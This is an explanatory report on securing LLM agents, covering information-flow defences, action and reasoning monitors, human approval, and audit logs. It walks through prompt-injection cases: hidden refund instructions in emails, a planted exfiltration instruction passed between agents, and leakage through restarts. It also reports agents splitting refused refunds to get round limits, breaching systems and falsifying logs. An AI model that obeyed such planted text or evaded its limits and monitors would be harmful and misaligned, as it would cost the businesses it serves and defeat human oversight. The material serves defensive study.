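CaMeL's central guarantee is control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define as restricting the agent's tool calls to a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can supply values and influence which of the plan's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step. The policies also guarantee that no tool call goes ahead if the labels on its inputs break a rule.

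Both guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The user's request, the planning model, the tool descriptions and the tools' own code are trustworthy. A compromised scheduling component would break this assumption.
- The labels are correct. If the retailer labels every field in its customer database as trusted, a fraudster can put instructions in the delivery notes.
- The policies forbid the harm in question. Somebody has to write them and keep them up to date.
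- The software tracks every value wherever it goes.

The guarantees don't cover mistakes that happen without an attacker. If the planning model misinterprets the retailer's request, it can write a program that refunds the wrong charge even though every label is correct.

FIDES has a narrower guarantee for secrets. It prevents the agent from directly copying private data to people who aren't allowed to read it, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls might still infer something about the data from the sequence of calls. Costa and colleagues chose this limit because a stricter rule would forbid almost all visible actions after the agent had read something private.

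The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Garby and colleagues found several gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich" and changes it only if the customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program never changes the flag, so CaMeL leaves it labelled as public even though it now reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also doesn't track its restarts of failed programs, so an attacker could use repeated restarts to extract a secret one bit at a time. Inserting an untrusted value into text also made CaMeL treat the value as trusted.

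Garby and colleagues responded by building a small programming language for agents and proving its security with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Roughly, the theorem shows that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the probabilities of the trusted results, except by affecting whether a run finishes. The proof covers the software that actually runs the agent, including any code a model writes during the run. But an agent may deliberately relabel untrusted data as trusted, which is called endorsing it, and the guarantee against untrusted influence is weaker for anything that depends on that data.

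The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together, even if each agent keeps to its own plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents without extra policies and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the resulting summary, with the planted text, in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that request as a trusted instruction from its user, so its planning model read the planted text and added the email to its plan.

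A support agent that forwards a summary of a complaint to a billing agent would have the same weakness. The remedy is to send instructions and data separately and have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent was protected individually, and zero when instructions and data were sent separately.

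### Tasks that do not fit

The most common objection to protective designs is that they make agents less useful. Kolluri and colleagues reply that the usual comparison is unfair because it assumes that both protected and unprotected agents work unsupervised, whereas many real products ask for approval before any consequential action. When they counted only the AgentDojo tasks that an agent could finish without needing approval, the protected agents did better. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent completed 24%, FIDES 50% and Prudentia 59%.

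This is a good answer for an organisation that would otherwise have employees approve everything. It is less persuasive for a retailer that is willing to let its agent issue refunds of up to $50 without approval, because every task the design blocks is then a loss.

CaMeL lowers task completion less when the models are stronger. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates industrial tasks to four others, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The stronger models are apparently better at writing a program for data they haven't seen.

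Even the best model can't fully plan a task whose next step depends on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues put 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks and about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks in this category.

One way to handle these tasks is to restrict the information that reaches the planner. For example, FIDES can have the quarantined model answer only yes or no to whether an email asks for a meeting. A policy can accept that answer because a single bit can hardly contain an instruction. Another way is to have the planner write branches in advance for expected situations. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this to agents that operate a computer through its screen. One model writes the whole program, with loops and branches, before another model processes any screenshots.

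Where neither is enough, a person or a model has to endorse the untrusted data. Prudentia can prompt the user to do this. In Kolluri and colleagues' example, a user who endorses an emailed to-do list of ten items makes one decision instead of approving ten separate actions. That saves time, but a hidden eleventh item would be trusted too. Randori's planning model writes endorsements into its program before it receives any outside data. Without these endorsements, Randori's task completion with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%.

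A planner can also undo the protection by being too helpful. Asked to follow a file's instructions precisely, CaMeL's planning model wrote a loop that could run any tool the file named. The plan was fixed in advance, but it let whoever wrote the file choose the actions. Attacks succeeded through this loop when the policies were switched off.

The hardest objection to answer is that an agent may act on false content. Both of Randori's failures came from a task in which the user asks the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker replaces the file with a different payment request. The agent did what the user had asked. Labels record where a statement came from but can't show whether it is true. Garby and colleagues report similar residual cases in CaMeL, FIDES and a fourth system, tacit, such as hotel reviews that an agent quoted word for word. They regard these cases as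 a limit of information-flow control in general.

An attacker can also change an answer without changing the agent's actions. Suppose a manager asks for a summary of the week's complaints. Hidden text in one email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. The agent would still send it to the right person, so a policy that checks only the tool and the recipient would allow it. A stricter policy could also require the content to be trusted, but it would block every summary of customers' emails.

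The retailer can check a reported duplicate charge against its own records, but it cannot check a report of a broken parcel that way. If the program also refunded faulty goods automatically, only the refund limits would contain the loss from false reports.

### Use in products

These designs have begun to reach commercial software. Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, and Microsoft's documentation lists FIDES in the core package. Developers can therefore add labels and policy checks without building the tracking software, but they still have to decide which data to trust and which tools need protection.

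Availability is weak evidence of use, and Microsoft gives no adoption figures. According to the same announcement, most agents in production still rely on a defensive system prompt, which tells the model to ignore malicious instructions, or on a hand-written allowlist. Meta says it still prefers to satisfy the Rule of Two with conventional software guardrails and human approval.

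## How often do monitors and human approvers stop a harmful action in time?

Fixed limits and protective designs still allow some harmful actions, such as a retailer's $40 refund to the wrong customer. Monitors and human approvers check actions one at a time and can stop some of the harmful ones, but their success rates differ greatly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers, working with a coding agent, each received one clearly dangerous command to approve or reject. The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while an automatic monitor stopped 89%. A monitor that only sends alerts may be just as accurate, but the retailer may have lost the money by the time anyone responds. Most of the alerts will also be false if harmful actions are rare.

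### What a monitor can read and do

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. For an LLM agent, there are four main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | In the support agent | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
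|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The customer's email, the results of an account lookup | Hidden instructions | Mistakes the agent makes without an attacker |
| Tool calls | A request to refund $900 | A harmful action, whatever caused it | Whether a plausible refund is justified |
| Stated reasoning | Text the model writes before acting, such as "the finance team has authorised this" | Why the agent chose the action | Reasons the model never writes down |
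| Internal activity | The numbers the model computes as it processes the email | Signs of unwritten reasons | Anything the monitor misinterprets |

A monitor that finds something suspicious can block the action, pause it until a person or a slower monitor has checked it, or let it run and send an alert. Only blocking and pausing can prevent the action. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes "asynchronous monitoring" of the company's own agents from "blocking interventions". A milder response is to add a warning to the text the agent is reading, which works only if the agent heeds it.

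### Injection filters and action monitors

An injection filter examines text for signs of an attack. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the security lab of the Chinese company Ant Group, presents four filters for injections and other threats to agents. The lab tested them on about 93,000 messages in 133 languages, nearly half of them harmful. Every filter had an F1 score of at least 94%. F1 combines precision, the share of alerts that are real, with recall, the share of harmful messages detected. On 3,435 examples adapted from other benchmarks, including AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the largest filter scored 91.3%. The filters wrote out their reasoning in these tests. A faster mode takes about 50 milliseconds, fast enough to check every email before the agent reads it.

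An F1 score doesn't show how many emails from honest customers a filter would flag. If precision and recall were both 94% on the lab's test of incoming messages, the filter would flag about 50 of every 1,000 harmless ones. The tests may also be easier than a real inbox, because for AgentDojo and AgentDyn the lab separated the injected text from the surrounding material before giving it to the filter. The filters also check one message at a time, so they aren't meant to detect harm that becomes apparent only over several steps.

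An action monitor examines what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company's coding agent combines an action monitor with an injection filter. The filter scans whatever the tools return and adds a warning if the text looks like an attack. The action monitor then works as follows:

1. Actions that only read files, or that edit files within the current project, run without review.
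2. For most other actions, a classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs.
3. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model reasons about it before making a final decision.
4. After a block, the agent learns the reason and can try a safer approach. Three consecutive blocks, or 20 in one session, send the matter to a person.

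Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier because they might lead it to allow a harmful action. It also withholds tool outputs because they can contain prompt injections. As a result, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented.

This arrangement suits a programmer, whose own messages show what the agent should do. In the support inbox, however, the customer's email is a tool output, so a monitor that couldn't see it wouldn't know whether the customer had asked for a refund. The retailer could instead give the monitor the customer's order history, which a fraudster can't write in.

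The table shows Anthropic's results for auto mode. The false alarm rates come from 10,000 real tool calls by its employees.

| Test | Dangerous actions stopped | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted, first stage alone | 93.4% | 8.5% |
| The same 52 actions, both stages | 83% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, first stage alone | 98.2% | 8.5% |
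| The same 1,000 attempts, both stages | 94.3% | 0.4% |
| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 89% | – |
| Synthetic attacks from the AI safety company Apollo Research | 88%, then 93% after improvements | – |

The 52 real actions are the best evidence about an agent's own mistakes, but the sample is small. The two stages together missed about nine of them, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

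Sharma and colleagues, who are outside the company, found that auto mode missed about 13% of AgentDojo attacks, which is a similar rate. Detection rates generally fall when attackers adapt to a particular monitor, so tests with fixed attacks probably overstate the protection against a determined fraudster.

Action monitors face a further problem when one agent delegates work to another, because the second agent's monitor treats the first agent's instruction as the user's request, so everything appears authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when an agent delegates it, and reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first agent. A retailer whose support agent passes refunds to a billing agent would need similar checks.

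### Reading the model's reasoning and internal activity

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. In the support agent, the reasoning behind a $900 refund might mention an authorisation that appears only in the customer's email, which would suggest an injection. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, tested weaker models as monitors of stronger agents. It found that monitors performed better and gained more from extra computing time when they could read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's answers also helped.

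This source of evidence may not last. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls it "fragile" and warns that technical and commercial pressures could eliminate it. There are already signs of decline. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor's detection rate can therefore fall when the retailer upgrades its agent's model, even if attacks don't change, so each upgrade calls for a new test.

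Some monitors read a model's internal activity instead of its written output. One kind, a probe, is a small classifier that looks for a particular pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking as it happens. A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Probes need little enough computation to run continuously, but someone has to decide in advance what they should look for.

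*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that translates activations into ordinary language. It trains two copies of a model together. One writes a description of a set of activations, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards a close match, so the description has to carry information about the activations. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. However, training does not directly reward true descriptions, so a plausible one can still be wrong.

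Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Because these monitors still need improvement and evaluation, they are better used as a secondary control than as the primary one.

Most companies that deploy agents could not build these monitors themselves. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that reading a model's internal activity requires its weights, the numbers fixed during training. The retailer rents its model and doesn't have the weights, so it depends on whatever monitoring the provider offers. Henry, who builds probes, also cautions that they detect the presence of a concept, not an intention.

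### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a large company's agents carry out 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor detects 90% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

At two minutes per alert, employees would need almost 34 hours to check one day's alerts, and they would find nothing in more than 99% of them.

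Better detection barely raises the share of alerts that are real. A monitor that detected every harmful action would still produce only 10 true alerts among 1,010. The false alarm rate matters much more because it applies to nearly all of the 100,000 actions. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

Staged review reduces false alarms by running a slower, more careful check only on actions that a quick check has flagged. With auto mode's rates for real actions, the fast stage in this example would flag about 8,500 harmless actions a day, and the second stage would reduce them to 400. About 2% of the remaining alerts would be real, compared with 0.1% after the first stage. But the second stage can only dismiss alerts, so it can't catch anything the first stage missed. It also dismisses some real alerts, which is why auto mode's detection rate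 fell from 93% to 83%.

Another stage is most useful if it relies on different evidence from the earlier stages. Suppose a program compares each remaining alert with the company's records, and this removes 95% of the false alarms while keeping 95% of the real ones. Employees then have about 28 alerts a day to check, of which eight are real. They can do this in an hour, but the whole system now detects 79% of harmful actions instead of 83%.

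Reviewing fewer actions also reduces the workload. If 90,000 of the actions are harmless and can skip the monitor, false alarms fall from 1,000 to about 100, and about 8% of alerts are real. However, the company has to correctly identify which actions are harmless. AgenTRIM treated opening a web page as low-risk, and most of the attacks it missed used that action.

Employees can also review the most serious alerts first. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation just after it responds and gives it a priority for human review. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false alarm rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The comparison doesn't measure the harm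 that both missed. But since June, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found.

False alarms are much less of a problem when a monitor blocks actions automatically and the agent can recover. After a false alarm in auto mode, the agent usually has to make one more attempt, and nobody has to read an alert. A blocking monitor may therefore be acceptable even if its false alarm rate would overwhelm a team of reviewers. The support agent can't recover as easily, because an honest customer's refund has no safer alternative. An employee would have to handle each refund that the monitor wrongly blocked.

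### How long detection takes

OpenAI uses a monitor to review its own coding agents' interactions after they end. According to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, the monitor assigns each interaction a severity level within 30 minutes of its end and alerts security staff to possible problems. The monitor reviewed tens of millions of records of agents' work in about five months. OpenAI's long-term goal is to block actions before they run.

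Thirty minutes is fast compared with a weekly log review, but the delay begins only when the interaction ends. If the support agent worked in eight-hour sessions and paid a fraudulent $40 refund every minute from the start of one, it could pay out $20,400 before the monitor reported anything. The retailer's daily limit of $1,000 would stop the refunds after 25 minutes. For agents that work in long sessions, this kind of monitor should check the work at intervals during the session.

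An alert stops a harmful action only if somebody reads it, recognises the problem and acts before the damage is complete. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions, later filters keep 90% of those alerts, reviewers recognise the problem in 80% of the alerts they see, and half of their responses come in time. The system then stops about 32% of harmful actions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). A published detection rate often covers only the first of these figures, so the retailer should test the whole process, including at night.

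Some attacks take long enough that an alert raised after they begin can still help. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry quotes OpenAI's report that the monitor it now uses to read models' reasoning "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and alerted security more than a day before the breach. That monitor was not running at the time, so this is OpenAI's estimate.

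### What people do with approval requests

Much of the evidence on human approval comes from coding agents, which may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, and 97% according to its August 2026 account.

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a feature called Auto-review replaces the user as approver with a separate agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe it as a safer default for coding agents, and it approves around 99% of the requests it receives. A perfectly attentive person would also approve 99% of requests if only one in a hundred was harmful. Judging an approver therefore requires knowing how often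 it approves the harmful requests.

In Anthropic's experiment with the 1,053 testers, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about. They rejected 143 of the commands. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's performance stayed the same. This decline is evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. But fatigue can't fully explain the misses, since even fresh testers missed about five commands in six.

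Adding these approvers to the monitor would have raised the share of commands stopped only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6% (943 of the 1,053). They blocked only 6 commands that the monitor allowed, while the monitor blocked 800 that they approved.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and programmers who could lose a real database might be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often. But the difference between 14% and 89% is so large that neither problem seems likely to reverse the result.

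Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn them off. As of June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

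When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans. This isn't a detection rate, because users may reject a plan for being poor rather than dangerous. But it suggests that people exercise more judgement when they are occasionally asked about what the agent is going to do than when they are constantly asked to approve technical commands.

### Replacing routine prompts with a classifier

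Auto mode and Auto-review both remove most routine approval prompts. With Auto-review, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval. Most of its actions run inside a sandbox without review, and the reviewing agent considers only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that this reviewer can approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised.

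OpenAI's reviewer typically sees tool outputs and the agent's visible updates, which Anthropic withholds from its reviewer. It can therefore check where a file name or an account number came from. But it also reads text that an attacker may have written, so an injection could influence both the agent and its reviewer.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without these reviewers and other safeguards, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but auto mode had almost nothing to stop because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack by themselves. The test therefore does not settle which approach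 is better, and OpenAI has released a newer version since.

Neither result shows that a classifier can replace careful human review. Anthropic describes auto mode as an improvement for users who would otherwise skip permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who examine every action. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

### When approval is a real barrier

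Human approval can stop a harmful action when the software holds the action until it is approved and the approver has the time, information and authority to refuse it. If the support agent proposes five refunds a day above $50, an employee can open each order and compare it with the charges on the customer's card, which should come directly from the payment service. If the employee sees only the agent's summary, "Customer charged twice, refund $900", approval is a formality, because a manipulated agent could write the same summary. Approval also becomes a formality if requests arrive every minute, or if a manager criticises the employee for each delay.

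A person can also judge cases that no fixed limit covers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, so it could pay for a renewal, but renewing commits the company to a new contract, which was not part of the agent's task. An employee who had to approve new commitments would have a good chance of noticing this.

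Approval covers only the action under review. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent reads customers' records and drafts a message to somebody outside the company. A person can refuse to send the message, but the agent has already read the records and could still leak them by another route. The retailer therefore needs to limit which records the agent can read, even if an employee approves every reply.

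The retailer can test whether its approvers stop harmful requests by copying Anthropic's experiment. It can occasionally insert a fake request that employees should reject, such as a refund to a card that was never used for a purchase, and make sure no money moves if someone approves it. If employees approve most of these requests, the retailer should not rely on them for large refunds. It could send them fewer requests with better information, or set a hard limit that their approval cannot override.

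## What do logs contribute?

When a wrongful refund gets past the spending limits, the monitor and the employee who approves refunds, the retailer needs a log to find out what happened and undo what it can. Live monitors also depend on logs, though a log doesn't stop an attack by itself. Many agents' logs are too incomplete or too easy to falsify for these purposes. A detailed log also creates a risk, because it collects customers' data and the agent's keys in one place.

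### Reconstructing a wrongful refund

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what an investigator has to establish: what the agent did, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy. The support agent's log should therefore record who asked for the work, what the agent read, each tool call with its parameters, the permission behind the call, and the result. An entry showing that the refund tool ran is of little use without the amount.

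Suppose a customer receives a $900 television and then emails about a late parcel, with an instruction in white text to refund the whole order. The retailer's payment key allows refunds of up to $50 each, and its policy allows $1,000 a day in total. The next morning, an accountant notices eighteen refunds on one order. The log contains these entries:

| Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14 | Task begins | Support agent 3 opens ticket 5512, from a verified customer address |
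| 02:14 | Agent reads the email | Full text, including the white text |
| 02:14 | Account lookup | Parameter: sender's address. Result: one order, a $900 television, delivered |
| 02:15 | Refund call | Parameter: $900. Result: refused, over the key's $50 limit |
| 02:16–02:33 | 18 refund calls | Parameters: $50 each, same order. Permission: policy version 7. Result: paid |
| 02:34 | Reply to customer | Full text |

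The accountant can work backwards from the refunds:

1. She searches for the order number and finds that the support agent, not an employee, issued the refunds while handling ticket 5512.
2. She compares the log with the payment service's own records, which also show eighteen payments.
3. She opens the email as the agent received it and finds the hidden instruction. The account lookup had shown that the television arrived, so nothing in the retailer's records supported a refund.
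4. She sees that the payment service refused a $900 refund first. The hidden text didn't mention instalments, so the agent apparently split the sum itself to get around the limit.
5. She checks the eighteen calls against policy version 7. All of them complied, because the policy did not limit the number of refunds on one order.
6. She searches other emails for similar hidden text, in case the same trick worked elsewhere.

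The fourth step would fail if the log left out refused calls. Nian and colleagues give a similar example, in which a policy check blocks an agent's email and the agent sends a modified version after a person approves it. Without a record of the blocked attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the final email was routine or a way around the policy.

A missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. If the retailer requires an employee to approve refunds for goods that customers haven't returned, but the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule, even if more events of other kinds are recorded.

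### Four uses of the same log

The first use of logs is live detection. A program that read each entry as it arrived could have suspended the agent after the third refund on the order, limiting the cost to $150 instead of $900. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) contrasts two incidents. AISI's monitoring detected unusual traffic from an agent under test, and staff contained the incident within an hour. In Australia, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public government files on 18 June, but nobody notified the affected agency until 10 September.

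An investigation can begin days later and needs much more detail than an alert does. To trace the television refunds, the accountant needed the full email and the refused call, neither of which a count of refunds would include.

Assigning responsibility requires a record of everyone and everything involved in the decision. In the example, the customer wrote the hidden instruction, the agent split the refund, and somebody at the retailer approved a policy with no per-order limit. The log can establish these facts, but people still have to decide who should bear the loss. The retailer may also have to convince a bank or a court, so it matters whether an outsider can trust the log.

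The retailer can also use the log to improve its other controls. It might allow only one automatic refund per order, and pause the agent whenever it retries a refused payment in smaller amounts. Before adopting either rule, the retailer could apply it to past refunds and count the honest customers it would have affected.

The log was complete on the night of the attack, but the retailer still lost $900 because no person or program read it before morning. It is also unclear whether a log's existence deters anyone, and *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves that question to future field experiments.

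A log is useful after an attack even if nobody read it at the time, because the retailer has to know what the agent changed before it can restore anything. If the agent also altered some customer records, the retailer can use the log to reverse those changes. Otherwise, it may have to leave unknown damage in place or restore everything from an old backup, which would erase legitimate changes too. Nian and colleagues found that investigators can recover some of the information about responsibility when ordinary logs are missing, but depending on this would be risky.

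### Whether anyone can check the log

An agent that can write to its own log can destroy the evidence of what it did. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an insider asks a software-update agent to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs.

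Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

- With no protection, someone can alter an entry without leaving a trace.
- An append-only log prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries.
- In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a kind of checksum of the previous one, so changing an entry breaks the links after it.
- A signed log carries digital signatures that an outsider can verify without relying on the original system.

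In tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is rarely a good reason to skip either step.

A hash chain can show that nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it, but the entry may have been false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Aider a hash chain and made its software falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

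Logs can have gaps even if nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several together, SWE-agent refused them and recorded neither the calls nor the refusal. For this reason or a similar one, calls were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. A gap like this could have hidden the refused $900 refund.

Careful reading does not reliably reveal such problems. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 logs and asked three models and a group of people to identify the altered versions. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. By majority vote, the people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

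Comparing the log with an independent record worked much better. Software outside the agent recorded which programs ran on the machine and what messages the model received and sent. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. However, none of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the agent's own software.

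The retailer already has some independent records. The payment service lists refunds and the mail server stores messages, so either could reveal an action missing from the agent's log. Neither would show what the model received or which calls the agent's software refused. To capture those, the retailer would need a separate recorder between the agent's software and the model, or copies of the exchanges from the model's provider.

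### What auditability scores measure

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, studied whether agents' documented configurations would support an investigation. They used a bill of materials (an inventory of a product's parts) that lists what an agent can access, remember, change and delegate, and what it logs. They completed it for 13 open-source systems, which included coding agents, retrieval agents (which look up documents to answer questions) and multi-agent systems. They also used 52 risk scenarios to check whether the inventory contained the information a reviewer would need to notice each risk. These scenarios did not involve attacks on running agents.

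Fixed rules then match an agent's features to controls:

| Feature | Recommended controls | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| High autonomy and powerful tools | Least privilege, human approval, emergency stop, tamper-resistant logs | Issues refunds by itself |
| Lasting memory of sensitive data | Retention limits, retrieval logs, redaction, access control | Keeps notes on earlier complaints |
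| Communication with outsiders | Approval before sending, list of permitted domains | Replies to customers |

The support agent probably has all three features, so the retailer would get ten recommended controls. The rules explain why each control is relevant but don't identify a primary one.

The auditability score, out of 100, covers what the agent logs, how well the logs resist tampering and how long the agent keeps them. It also covers checksums of tool descriptions, records of where components came from, and control over changes to prompts. Coding agents had the highest average, 34.6, and retrieval agents the lowest, 21.0. Dutta and Moharir conclude that many agents can take consequential actions without keeping enough evidence to reconstruct an incident reliably.

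Such scores can help a retailer notice missing logs before it deploys an agent. The inventory can also show when a new version is harder to audit. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the agents' inventories, such as turning off logging or removing an approval step, and their software detected all of them. But it can detect only changes that appear in the inventory.

A score based on a declared configuration cannot show whether the log is complete or true. SWE-agent was one of the coding agents in the highest-scoring group, yet its logs had the gaps that Dai and colleagues found. The averages come from only a few agents of each type, and the study did not test whether a higher score leads to faster or more accurate investigations. Dutta and Moharir describe their scoring as a way to help set priorities, not a safety certificate.

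### Why a full log can still be hard to use

A log that saves every model input in full grows quickly, because each input repeats all the earlier text. If each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the log stores about 1.3 million tokens, of which only 50,000 are new text. Saving each piece of text once and referring back to it avoids most of this duplication without losing evidence.

Even a compact log can be hard to interpret. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) points out that reviewers of a complete log must still work out which events matter to a particular conclusion. The paper's system links an agent's conclusions to the actions and files that support them. Finding the cause of a failure is especially hard when several agents work together. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on one benchmark of such failures, the best of three early methods identified the responsible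 step in only 14.2% of cases.

Tools can also do things that the agent's log doesn't record. The support agent's log records what the agent sent to a scheduling component and what came back, but a compromised component could copy customer records to another server before replying. So the retailer also needs the component's own logs or records of its network traffic. An investigator can match entries from different systems if every system labels them with the same task number.

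Chains of agents make it harder to find where an action began. Suppose the support agent asks a billing agent to issue a refund. The billing agent's log may show the payment but not the customer's email or the support agent's request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a unified log of exchanges between agents and recording each grant of authority from one agent to another. The ticket number should stay with the refund request until it reaches the payment service.

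Finally, a harmful action can look legitimate because it comes from a trusted identity. Eykholt and colleagues found that existing monitoring did not flag their attacks because the agents' actions came from trusted internal services. If several agents share an account, the log may not show which one acted. Each agent therefore needs its own identity and a log that links it to the customer or employee whose request it was handling. Goli also recommends that the software that authorises an action record its decision and the version of the policy it applied, so that investigators don't have to rely on the model's explanation.

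### Secrets in the log

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a refund contains much of what a thief would want. The support agent may have access only to the sender's record during each task, but its log accumulates all of those records. If 300 customers write in each night, the log could contain the messages and account details of 54,000 people after six months. It may also contain passwords or payment keys if the software doesn't remove them before saving tool calls.

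The retailer should remove keys and passwords before writing a log entry, since an investigator needs to know which key the agent used but not the key itself. Customers' emails are harder to redact, because removing too much could delete the hidden instruction that explains an attack. The retailer could keep full emails in a separate encrypted store that few people can open, and put only a reference and a checksum in the main log. It can then delete an old email without breaking the log's hash chain.

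### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act will require logs for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, but this requirement does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor its operation. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition. The required contents include the time of each use and the people who verified the results.

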